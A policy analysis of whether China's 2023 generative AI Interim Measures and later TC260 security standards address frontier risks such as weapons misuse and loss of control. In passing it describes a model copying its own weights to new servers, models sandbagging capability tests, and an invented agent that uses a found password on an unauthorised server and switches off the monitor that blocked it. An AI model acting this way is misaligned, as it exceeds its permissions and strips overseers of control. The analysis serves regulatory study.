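# Whether China's generative AI measures address frontier and catastrophic AI risk

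## The rules, the regulators and the risks in question

China's main rule on generative AI is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures), which seven government agencies jointly issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. They apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China, and most of their requirements for providers concern the content a service produces. This focus on content is typical of China's binding AI rules. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Sheehan and Singer (2025) judge that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of those rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

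People also worry that a very capable model could help someone build a weapon or mount a large cyberattack, or could escape human control. Chinese standards bodies have written about some of these dangers, and in October 2026 the commerce ministry cited human control over AI as one reason for new export curbs. But an official document can name a danger without requiring any company to act on it, so whether Chinese regulation addresses the gravest risks depends largely on what it obliges companies to do.

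### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI is a relative term. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it for particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. The report surveys the science and had advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, including China. As models improve, last year's frontier model may become unremarkable. A regulator who wants to write "frontier" into a rule therefore needs a stand-in that an inspector can check, such as the computing power used in training or a test score. A stand-in that triggers a duty is a capability threshold.

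A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale. This report considers the misuse of AI for weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Governments drew up a similar list at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.

CBRN misuse is the use of AI to help make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For example, a chatbot might tell someone with some college biology why his cultures of a dangerous bacterium keep dying. Such troubleshooting is a reasonable concern, since OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at it in one study of virology protocols that Bengio and colleagues describe. It is less certain that this help would enable anyone to build a weapon. One study found that AI systems without safeguards gave substantial help, beyond what the internet offers, with harmless stand-ins for the steps towards a bioweapon.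 Earlier and smaller studies had found little or no effect, and some experts hold that equipment, controlled materials and difficult lab work remain serious obstacles for a novice. Several large developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out the danger.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop or reverse. For example, a system that runs a company's servers might copy itself to machines elsewhere, and the engineers who shut down the original might be unable to find the copies. In at least one laboratory study, researchers presented a model with code and weights as its own, and it copied them to new servers when it had the chance. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and treat ordinary AI misbehaviour separately.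 Experts disagree widely about how likely the severe cases are, with some considering human extinction a plausible outcome and others considering the whole scenario implausible.

An AI system could undermine control only if it had the capabilities to do so, a propensity to use them that way, and a setting that gave it the necessary access and permissions. A rule can address any of these conditions. For instance, a limit on what a system may access is useful even if nobody knows how to measure its propensities.

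### Answers, abilities and actions

What a regulator examines also matters. An inspector can check the content of answers, meaning the text or images that reach users, by sampling. For example, the inspector can enter a thousand prompts and count the bad replies, treating refusals as passes.

A model's capability is what it could do for someone who got around its refusals. That capability is in the trained parameters, or weights, before anyone uses the model, and a model that refuses every test prompt may still have it. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, because an attacker can use them offline, where no overseer can see. Some dangerous capabilities are also found in tools other than chatbots. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools that found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of them.

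AI can also cause harm through its behaviour. An AI agent plans and carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a payment account. One of those steps, such as deleting a log or logging in to somebody else's server, can be harmful even when everything the agent writes is unobjectionable, so a content filter would not detect the harm.

### Who makes the rules

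The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads the regulation of generative AI. According to Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, this role grew out of its earlier work on online content and algorithms, which included rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, and on deepfakes, in force from January 2023. The rules on recommendation algorithms set up a register in which companies must file algorithms that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. Certain public AI services must complete security assessment and filing, a process of checks and registration with the authorities that builds on that system.

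Six other bodies signed the Interim Measures with the CAC: the National Development and Reform Commission (the planning ministry), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Education, the Ministry of Public Security, and the broadcasting regulator.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC and provides most of the technical detail. It drafts AI security standards and released the second AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025 with CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre. The framework's acknowledgements list Alibaba and Huawei alongside universities and state-linked laboratories, so some of the firms that will have to follow later standards helped shape the thinking behind them.

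The Ministry of Commerce became involved with AI models through trade policy. It maintains a catalogue of technologies that Chinese firms may not export, or may export only under licence. On 16 October 2026, it and the science ministry proposed adding advanced AI to the catalogue. The commerce ministry's spokesperson, quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), spoke of preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control.

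### What binds and what does not

These bodies issue texts of very different legal weight. Titles don't reliably show a text's rank, since "measures" and "provisions" can have the same one. The first three rows of the table follow the Legislation Law, the statute on how China makes law, as given in China Daily's English text, *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023).

| Instrument | Issuer | Force |
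|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; only the Constitution ranks higher |
| Administrative regulation | State Council (the cabinet) | Binding; may not contravene a law |
| Departmental rule | One or more ministries or agencies | Binding; needs a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Binding on the technical points it covers |
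| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | Voluntary, though regulators can rely on it |
| Technical document | TC260 | Guidance below the level of a national standard |
| Framework | TC260 and partner bodies | Not binding |

The Interim Measures are a departmental rule, which limits what they can contain. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry may not use a rule to add to anyone's obligations unless a law or a State Council instrument gives it grounds. So the CAC could not order companies to halt training once a model reaches a certain level of ability unless it found a basis in higher law. How hard that would be depends on how broadly the higher law is worded. Departmental rules also have equal force, so if a commerce ministry rule and a CAC rule conflicted over the same model, the State Council would have to decide between them.

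A document's legal rank, however, does not show how much it requires of companies. The Cybersecurity Law is at the top of the table, but the AI clause that the legislature added in 2025 brought no new legal requirements, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Near the bottom is a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024, with detailed safety requirements for generative AI services. TC260 then used it as the basis for a draft national standard, which was meant for providers to use in assessing themselves and for the regulator to use as a reference. A company that has to pass an assessment has good reason to follow a "voluntary" text if the regulator uses that text to judge it.

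Frameworks can also lead to binding requirements. TC260 issued the first one in September 2024 and four months later circulated a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does. That forecast is reasonable, but a framework is not binding just because binding rules may follow it.

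### One word for safety and security

These texts are also hard to interpret in English because the Chinese word *ānquán* covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" when something might go wrong and "security" when somebody might attack, a distinction that Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) illustrates with aviation safety and airport security. *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024), a chapter by linguists, treats even "security" and its German and Chinese counterparts as similar but different concepts.

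Translators have to choose between "security" and "safety". The Chinese drafters of the national standard on generative AI services gave its English title as "Basic security requirements". *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the draft by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "Basic Safety Requirements" on the grounds that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and much less with deliberate abuse or sabotage.

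English usage does not settle the matter either. CSET would class stopping a terrorist from exploiting a chatbot as security. Bengio and colleagues would class it as safety, because they count protection against malicious misuse as safety and use "security" for a system's resistance to hacking and leaks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Chinese ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally from those held elsewhere. At the least, the word "safety" in an English title is not evidence that a Chinese document deals with catastrophic risk. The draft standard that CSET translated is mostly about stopping models from producing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable.

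### Five questions for any instrument

What an instrument does about catastrophic risk comes out more reliably from five questions than from its title.

1. Whom does it cover? The firm that trains a model, the firm that builds an app on it and the hobbyist who posts a modified copy online may be three separate parties. The Interim Measures put model developers and app builders together as "providers", and Asia Society found no separate treatment of open-source developers in them.

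2. At what stage does it apply? Training, use inside the company and release to the public are the main candidates. If a duty begins only at release, a finished model can be at work inside a company for as long as the company likes before anyone has to look at it.

3. What must the developer test: content, capability or behaviour? The quality of the test counts as well. In some experiments models have scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions, so a model that ought to fail may pass.

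4. Which result triggers which duty? Specialists call this an if-then commitment. The *if* can look like the ratings in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model. The developer rated loss-of-control risk as "Limited" because it saw no material erosion in its ability to audit what the model had done, to measure its behaviour before release and to intervene. A model that resisted correction beyond its operator's control could rate as "Critical". In a regulation there would also have to be a *then*, such as holding back the release, informing a ministry or locking down the weights.

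5. Who enforces it? It may be a ministry that can punish, or nobody but the company itself. The answer can even vary within one document. In the October 2026 export announcement, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains, the additions to the catalogue were a draft open for comment, while a duty to register exports of the same technologies applied at once.

### Three test cases

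Three invented cases give the questions something definite to bite on.

A user of a chatbot open to the public in China might say he is a vaccine researcher, describe his failed attempts to grow a dangerous pathogen and ask what to change. The company running the chatbot screens its answers, but the underlying model contains the relevant knowledge, and claims of legitimate research have got people past such filters before. Any harm in this case would come through a reply to a member of the public.

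Another company has trained a model but has not released it. Its engineers use it every day to write code and speed up their research. In an internal trial, the model finds unknown flaws in widely used software and combines them into working attacks. The company may release the model next year, release a weakened version, or never release it. In the meantime, a thief could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could do damage on the company's own network.

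In the last case, a firm asks an agent to find out why its payment system is slow and to fix it. The agent has a login and a list of the machines it is allowed to access. It traces the fault to a supplier's server, which is not on the list, finds a password in an old file, logs in and changes the settings. When a monitoring program blocks its next step, it switches the program off. Nobody told the agent to access the server or disable the monitoring, and a censor would not object to anything it wrote. The firm can still shut the agent down, so this is not loss of control in the strict sense. It might be if the agent had wider permissions and could keep itself running.

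## What the 2023 Interim Measures require and what they leave out

Of the three test cases, only the chatbot user with the failing cultures clearly falls under the Interim Measures. The Measures don't cover the company's unreleased model. Whether they cover the agent depends on who supplied it, though this makes little difference to anyone's obligations. Most of these results follow from an article on scope that the drafters rewrote between April and July 2023.

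### From the April draft to the July text

The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It approved the final text on 23 May and issued it with the six other agencies on 10 July. Sun and Zeng compare the two versions in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. They think it likely that Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and other technology companies influenced several of the changes, along with research institutes linked to the industry ministry.

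In DigiChina's English translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the draft covers the research, development and use of generative AI products as well as services to the public. The Chinese original, printed below the translation, is more ambiguous. It can be read as covering only those who develop or use such products to serve the public in China, which would leave pure research out of scope. The final text resolved the ambiguity with a new paragraph exempting companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering a service to the public in China. According to *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, this greatly reduced the burden on companies developing models and reassured businesses that wanted to use generative AI internally.

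Cai (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, set the two Chinese texts side by side. Besides the scope, these changes matter most for dangerous uses of AI:

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public (Art. 6) | For services that can sway public opinion or mobilise society (Art. 17) |
| Illegal output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur (Art. 15) | Stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline for the retraining (Art. 14) |
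| Misuse by users | Suspend or end the service; writing malicious software is one of the examples (Art. 19) | Warn, restrict, suspend or end the service, keep records and report; no examples (Art. 14) |
| Identity of users | Real names (Art. 9) | No such article |
| Fines set by the rule itself | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | None (Art. 21) |

The draft's phrase about malicious software, which the final text dropped, was the only place where either version named a technical means of cyberattack. The practical loss may be small, because writing malware for a criminal purpose is presumably still an "illegal activity" under the final text. The drafters also removed "code" from the list of things that generative AI produces, but the final list ends with "other content", which leaves room for code. They deleted the article on real names too, but it only repeated a duty from the Cybersecurity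 Law, which the deletion did not repeal.

The final text is stricter than the draft in two respects. It adds content "endangering national security and interests" to what a service must not generate, and it requires providers to report illegal content and illegal use to the authorities. Any argument that the Interim Measures already cover weapons misuse depends heavily on these additions.

### Whom the rule covers

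The final text, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), has 24 articles. Article 2 covers anyone who uses generative AI to offer generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. The Measures therefore apply to a foreign company that serves people in China, but not to a Chinese company that offers a model only to customers abroad, however capable the model is. Under Article 20, the CAC can have "technical measures" taken against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which in practice means blocking it.

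The drafters did not define "the public". *A Red Flag?* (Abiri and Huang, 2023) argues from the word's use in Chinese criminal and administrative law that it includes companies, as long as the provider has not decided in advance who its customers will be. Sun and Zeng point to an expert opinion on the CAC's own WeChat account, which supported internal use of the technology and its supply between exempt bodies. The two views are compatible. A developer is probably exempt if it builds a system for one particular bank, but probably not if it sells the same system to any firm that signs up.

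It is also unclear how the Measures treat a company that runs a public chatbot and has a stronger model it has not released. Article 2 exempts organisations that have not provided a service to the public. Taken literally, this might mean the company loses the exemption for everything it does, because it already provides the chatbot. 段 and colleagues read the exemption as applying to the technology rather than the organisation, so developing and using a model stay out of scope until the company offers that model to the public. On this reading, the Measures cover the chatbot but not the stronger model. This fits the rest of Article 2 better, because the opening paragraph applies the rules only to public services.

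Article 22's definition of a provider fits open-weight models badly. It covers any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to provide generative AI services, including through programming interfaces "and other means". With an interface, other people's software sends requests to a model that the provider still runs, whereas publishing the weights lets people download the model and run it themselves. A regulator might stretch "other means" to include a download page, but the resulting duties would make little sense because the publisher can't see what people do with their copies, stop a reply or suspend a user. On the ordinary reading, nobody has duties until someone builds a public service on the model, and the duties then fall on whoever runs that service. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer for their own use is not using a "service".

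This gap is more serious for weapons misuse than the gap for internal research. Someone who wants help with a pathogen and expects a public chatbot to refuse can download a model, remove its refusals and ask it instead. No article of the Interim Measures applies to that request or to the earlier decision to publish the model.

### What a provider has to do

Article 4 contains the main prohibitions. Providers and users must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security and interests, harms the country's image, or promotes terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred. The article also prohibits violent and obscene content and "false and harmful information". The list ends with a phrase that ties it to content that laws and administrative regulations already prohibit, so a lawyer could argue that the article adds little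 to existing law.

The article prohibits promoting or advocating (*xuānyáng*) terrorism. That wording covers a terrorist manifesto but not laboratory instructions that advocate nothing, although the instructions could do far more damage. If the article covers such instructions, it does so through its words on national security or through a later paragraph that prohibits endangering other people's physical or mental health.

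One paragraph of Article 4 covers a model's development as well as its output. It requires providers to take effective measures to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, sex, age or health when they design algorithms, choose training data, create and optimise the model, and run the service. The drafters could have imposed a similar duty for dangerous capabilities, but did not.

Article 7 requires providers to use training data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal ground for using personal information, and take effective measures to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. A collection of accurate, properly licensed virology protocols would satisfy all of these conditions. A company that builds an app on a foundation model must check where the model came from, but the article doesn't require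 it to check what the model can do. Article 8 covers data annotation, in which people label examples for a model to learn from. Providers must write clear instructions, train the annotators and check samples of their work.

The duties for running a service are mostly those of an online publisher. Under Article 9, providers are responsible as producers of online content and as handlers of personal information, and must sign agreements with registered users. They must also disclose whom and what the service is for and keep minors from depending on it too heavily (Article 10), protect what users type in (Article 11), and label images and video (Article 12). They must keep the service "safe, stable and continuous" so that people can use it normally (Article 13), and handle complaints (Article 15). The word for "safe" in Article 13, *ānquán*, can also mean "secure", but the sentence is about reliability.

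Scholars disagree about how strict these duties are. Abiri and Huang describe a system of liability for outcomes, in which the rule forbids certain results, lets the company choose how to prevent them, and makes no exception for a company that took proper care. They add that Chinese law usually judges whether a measure was "effective" by its results. Sun and Zeng see a shift from outcomes to conduct in the article on training data. The draft required providers to ensure that the data were true and accurate, while the final text requires only effective measures to improve them. Each description is right about different clauses, because the drafters softened the duties on accuracy and data quality but left the ban on prohibited content unqualified. The stricter standard applies to an answer that helps someone build a weapon, if Article 4 covers such an answer.

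Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. If the provider discovers a user engaged in illegal activity, it must warn the user or restrict or cut off the service, keep the records, and report the activity. These duties apply only once the provider discovers a problem. The article does not require providers to look for problems, for example by having experts try to get dangerous answers from the model before launch.

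### Assessment, inspection and penalties

Article 17 contains the heaviest procedural duty. It requires providers whose services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilisation" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The phrase comes from earlier internet rules issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The April draft named the *Provisions on the Security Assessment of Internet-based Information Services* (2018), which the CAC wrote with the Ministry of Public Security four years before ChatGPT was released. The final text refers only to "relevant state provisions". It also dropped the word "before", so Article 17 itself does not specify when the assessment must take place.

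In practice, companies treat it as a condition of launch. *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, calls it a pivotal step for bringing a product to market. Later technical standards set the numerical tests that a service has to pass.

Article 16 requires the ministries to write rules or guidelines that sort generative AI by type and grade. A capability threshold would fit naturally here, since a regulator could put the most capable models in the top grade and attach extra duties to them. But the article sets no criteria or deadline, and its reference to the technology's applications "in relevant industries and fields" suggests sorting by use, with medical or financial services graded higher than a tool for writing greeting cards. The article imposes nothing on companies until a ministry acts.

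Article 19 gives inspectors fairly wide powers. On request, a provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its annotation rules and the mechanisms of its algorithms, and must give necessary technical and data support. Sun and Zeng take this to mean handing over the actual training data and algorithms, but the article only requires the provider to explain the listed details and support the inspection. An inspector might well insist, though, that support includes access to the data. The English text of *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes "models" among the things a provider must explain, but the Chinese word is *guīmó*, which refers to the scale of the training data.

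Article 21 refers most penalties to other laws, chiefly those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, so fines are still possible. Abiri and Huang cite a fine of up to a million yuan under the Personal Information Protection Law for a company that refuses to correct a violation. Where those laws have no penalty, the authorities can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the fault. In serious cases, or if the provider refuses, they can order it to suspend the service. The final text does not let them order a provider to destroy a dangerous model or protect its weights better. Suspension also does not threaten a company that uses its model only internally, since it provides no service.

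Of the remaining articles, Article 1 states the measures' purposes, Article 18 lets users complain to the authorities, Article 23 keeps permit requirements in other laws in force, and Article 24 sets the date the measures take effect. Articles 3, 5 and 6 commit the state to encouraging innovation.

### Subjects missing from the text

A search of all 24 articles for the subjects that matter to frontier and catastrophic risk gives a short list of results.

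| Subject | In the Interim Measures |
|---|---|
| Model capability | Only the capacity to mobilise society (Art. 17) and the ability to generate content (Art. 22) |
| Computing power | Only as a resource to share, use efficiently and obtain from trustworthy suppliers (Art. 6) |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Nothing |
| Loss of control | Nothing |
| CBRN weapons | Nothing; the nearest words are terrorism, violence and national security (Art. 4) |
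| Internal deployment | Exempt if there is no service to the public (Art. 2) |
| Release of weights | Nothing |

The drafters' attitude is clear in Article 6, which treats computing power purely as a resource China should use better, not as a stand-in for capability. Readers of the translation in AGORA could miss this because it has "algorithm resources" where the Chinese has computing resources.

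### The three cases under the articles

The chatbot user who claims to be a vaccine researcher is using a service offered to the public in China, so Article 2 applies, and a general chatbot with a large audience would almost certainly need the assessment and filing that Article 17 requires. It is less clear whether the answer he wants would be prohibited content, because advice on keeping a bacterial culture alive is ordinary science in most conversations. If the authorities decided that this reply endangered national security, the company would have broken Article 4, and it would have to stop such replies, retrain the model and report the problem once it found out. If the company realised what the user was doing, it would have to restrict his access or cut him off, keep the records and report him.

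But the company can easily fail to realise this, because the user has a plausible story and his questions look like a student's. The Interim Measures don't require the company to find out before launch whether its model can explain how to fix the cultures, or whether a story about vaccines gets past its filters. The company has a duty not to produce the answer from the first day, but it only has to act on the problem once somebody notices it.

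Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts the unreleased model that finds flaws in software and combines them into working attacks, because the company does not offer it to the public. The Measures therefore do not require the company to test the model, limit which engineers can use it, guard its weights or tell any ministry that it exists. Other laws still apply to the company's computer networks, and an employee who used the model to attack somebody would be committing a crime.

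If the company later released a weakened version, Article 17 would require an assessment of the new service, provided it could sway opinion or mobilise people. The stronger original could keep running inside the company without outside review. Article 7 would apply to the released model's training data, so the authorities could ask whether the data were lawful and accurate. If the company never released anything, neither article would apply.

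Whether the Measures cover the agent that logs in to a supplier's server depends partly on who provided it. If the firm built the agent for its own use, Article 2 exempts the firm. If it bought the agent from a vendor that sells to any business, the vendor may be serving "the public" in Abiri and Huang's sense. The agent would also fit the definition of generative AI in Article 22, since its commands to the server are generated text.

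Even so, it is hard to find a duty that the vendor has broken. The commands contain nothing subversive, violent, obscene or false. Article 14 covers *users* who engage in illegal activity, but this user asked for something legal. The supplier might complain that the agent violated its lawful rights or business secrets, which Article 4 protects, but the article doesn't limit which machines an agent may enter, require a log of its actions, or require safeguards that stop it from switching off its own monitoring. Chinese regulators did not address agents separately until their 2026 rules.

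### How far a broad reading goes

The Interim Measures are easier to defend than the list of missing subjects suggests. A defender would probably begin with national security. The Measures flatly ban content "endangering national security and interests," a very broad phrase that the drafters added on purpose. No CAC official is likely to accept that a nerve gas recipe is permissible because it doesn't *promote* terrorism. A company that knows this will train its model to refuse such requests, and Article 14 pushes it to correct the model itself as well as filter the replies. The content rule therefore indirectly limits weapons misuse, without any regulator having to publish a list of dangerous biology questions that might itself help the wrong people.

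This argument is sound for public chatbots. Refusals hinder people with little skill or patience, especially novices who need help at every step. However, a user can split a dangerous question into several innocent ones, each with a lawful answer, and refusals don't stop anyone who has the model's weights. The clause is also so broad that companies can't tell from it how much effort it requires. They will most likely infer their priorities from the items listed explicitly in the same sentence, which begins with subversion and the socialist system.

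The national-security clause does not help with loss of control, because there is no illegal text for the provider to stop or remove.

The defender next argues that an authority that can hold up a launch can ask for almost anything in return, including evidence that a model won't help with weapons, without a new law. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) describes filing and assessment as the core regulatory requirements for generative AI products. It also reports that a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, because the developers lacked the licences that China's rules on synthetic content required. Sun and Zeng cite reports that eleven companies had completed their filings and "received approval" to serve the public by 4 September, but could not tell whether all eleven had been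 obliged to file.

The authorities therefore have real leverage, and Article 19 adds to it by letting inspectors ask how an algorithm works. But that leverage depends on whether a service could influence public opinion, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the service is. A chatbot that tells bedtime stories to ten million children probably qualifies, while a protein-design tool with two thousand professional users probably doesn't, though it might be much more useful to someone making a toxin. A model that stays inside the company is never subject to assessment.

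Relying on discretion also makes the requirements unpredictable. If officials do ask about pathogens in a private meeting with a company, outsiders can't know what they asked or what answer satisfied them, so the next company can't prepare for the question. A regulator might also ask one year and not the next. A company could in principle object to the demand under the Legislation Law's limit on departmental rules, but few companies that need the CAC's approval would risk doing so.

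The last argument in defence of the Interim Measures is that a rule on AI services need not repeat criminal law. Making a biological or chemical weapon, or breaking into other people's computers, is a crime whether or not the culprit used a chatbot. Half a sentence in Article 21 links the Measures to criminal law by providing that the authorities prosecute any violation that amounts to a crime.

The threat of prosecution deters some people, and it gives the police a reason to act on the reports that Article 14 requires. But prosecution comes only after someone has committed a crime or begun preparing for it, which is late for preventing a catastrophe. It also falls mainly on people who meant harm. A developer that never suspected its model could help with a toxin has committed no obvious crime, and Article 21 gives it no reason to find out. There may also be nobody to prosecute if a system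 causes damage that nobody intended, which is the worry about loss of control.

### Why the drafters concentrated on content

The background section of *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, a set of official answers to journalists' questions about the measures, quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo to value the development of general AI and to guard against its risks. It then lists four problems that generative AI had caused: the spread of false information, violations of rights in personal information, threats to data security, and bias and discrimination. The leadership was evidently thinking about general AI, but all four problems concern information.

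Even alarming language about AI referred to modest risks at the time. In *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance*, an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, Gong (2023) writes of the "uncontrollable risks" of AI such as ChatGPT and gives fraud as the example.

Abiri and Huang attribute the focus to the Communist Party's commitment to controlling information and keeping the country politically stable. A machine that can write endless plausible text for millions of people threatens both. They note that other governments also worry about the political effects of generative AI, but that China's long effort to watch and curate online debate suggests it is more sensitive to them. Their account is consistent with Sheehan and Singer's judgement of China's binding AI rules as a whole.

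Chinese scholars noticed the measures' narrow focus while the text could still be changed. At a seminar on the draft, which a Chinese newspaper reported on the day the CAC approved the final text, Su Yu of the People's Public Security University said that the draft was mainly about the security of information content. He counted six overlapping layers of protection, including controls on output, controls on training data, and reports from users, and thought some of them redundant. Xu Ke of the University of International Business and Economics objected that if regulators treated general-purpose AI as a matter of online content, their tools might not match their aims. He argued that the risks differ from one setting to another and have to be judged separately.

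Both men, like most of the critics, wanted lighter and better-targeted rules, not tests of bioweapon knowledge. The scholars who wanted stricter rules weren't thinking of weapons either. Liu Yanhong, an influential professor of criminal law, warned of three dangers from ChatGPT: false or biased information that gets past monitoring systems, information that hardens people's prejudices and leads to unrest, and more falsehoods than anyone can check. So neither side had a reason to raise dangerous capabilities.

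Existing law and the CAC's experience both favored regulating content and data. Article 1 bases the Interim Measures on four statutes, which cover cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress. Agencies that need a basis in higher law for every new duty will find it easier to write duties about content and data under those statutes than to limit a model's capabilities. The CAC also had a working system for filing algorithms and years of experience with online publishers, and it took only three months to extend both to chatbots.

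Abiri and Huang themselves offer another argument in the Interim Measures' favour. They believe the regulators meant to slow generative AI down, and that the delay, whatever its motive, could ease an international race in which each country cuts corners on safety to keep up with the others. If so, the Measures might reduce catastrophic risk even though they don't mention it.

The drafting history doesn't support this very well. Between April and July the drafters removed the fines and the three-month deadline, narrowed the assessment and added articles that promote innovation. Cai reads the final duties as more restrained than those of the draft, and Abiri and Huang acknowledge that the draft was more cautious than the final version. The remaining burden doesn't fit their argument either. Content rules can delay the launch of a chatbot, but the race they have in mind is to build more capable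 models, and Article 2 lets a company train as capable a model as it likes without having to explain it to anyone.

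## The security standards of 2024 and 2025

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment for some public services but doesn't specify what a company should check. On 29 February 2024 the standards committee TC260 supplied the checks in a technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (translated by CSET). Nearly all of the document deals with training data, safeguards for users and test questions.

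One sentence goes further by requiring providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI and to be cautious with AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. Providers must also focus on security risks such as the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

The Interim Measures contain nothing comparable. Deception and self-replication could help an AI system escape human control, and the rest of the sentence covers much of CBRN misuse and part of cyberattack risk. A company reading the sentence in March 2024 would have learned which risks worried the committee, but not how to address them.

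### A sentence outside the assessment

TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024) places the sentence at the end of Chapter 4, the general provisions, and words it as an obligation. The verb in the Chinese original is *yīng* ("shall"), which marks requirements, rather than *yí* ("should"), which marks recommendations.

However, the same paragraph begins by describing work that providers must do on their own, beyond the document's basic requirements. Section 9.1 limits the assessment to Chapters 5 to 8. For each provision in those chapters, a company records "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence or reasons, but it records nothing for Chapter 4. A company could therefore report that it fully met the requirements without asking whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent.

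The document also doesn't define self-replication, set a level of ability that counts as dangerous, or name anyone to inform if a model reaches it. The sentence covers those who offer generative AI services to the public, which answers only the first of the five questions to ask of any instrument. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk on the work of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, Ng noted the lack of concrete testing requirements for these risks.

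### Four versions in eighteen months

The sentence appears in only one of the four texts that TC260 and the national standards authorities published between October 2023 and April 2025.

| Text | Opening chapter | Long-term risks | What the assessment covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft technical document, October 2023 | General provisions | Absent | All provisions |
| TC260-003, February 2024 | General provisions | Present | Chapters 5 to 8 |
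| Draft national standard, May 2024 | Overview | Absent | Key provisions, in an appendix for reference |
| GB/T 45654-2025, April 2025 | None | Absent | All three chapters of requirements, in an appendix for reference |

The first version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), has a similar Chapter 4 without the final sentence, which the committee must have added over the winter. In the same revision, the committee narrowed the assessment. The October draft required companies to assess themselves item by item against the whole document, so they would have had to record a result for the long-term risks too. Nothing suggests that the drafters narrowed the assessment to avoid this. The rest of Chapter 4 is also hard to score, and they may simply have been tidying the document.

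Less than three months later, on 17 May 2024, TC260 posted a draft national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024). Its "Overview" covers the key issues that AI services "currently face", giving cybersecurity, data security and personal information as examples, and doesn't mention long-term risks.

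The authorities issued the final text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. It has no general provisions, and the contents page of the Chinese edition, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), lists training data immediately after definitions. The translation does not mention self-replication, malware or weapons.

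The final standards dropped the sentence about what an AI system might be able to do itself. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reached the same conclusion and described the final standards as focused on the risks of today's deployed models. That description is accurate, with one small qualification. The final text requires providers to inspect models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when it receives a particular input. This involves looking for behaviour that ordinary questions don't reveal, but the usual worry about backdoors is that an attacker planted them, not that the system might act on its own.

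The published texts don't explain the deletion. The format of a national standard may have contributed. In the final version, each group of requirements has an evaluation method, an expected result and a rule for judging the outcome, and "pay close attention" is hard to fit into that format. The drafters could have written a test instead, but a test for self-replication is much harder to agree on than a list of forbidden topics.

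The committee remained interested in frontier risks. In September 2024, four months after the draft, it published the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses them at length. Ng thought the framework might indicate how the standards bodies were thinking, but left open whether the final standard would address these risks, which it did not.

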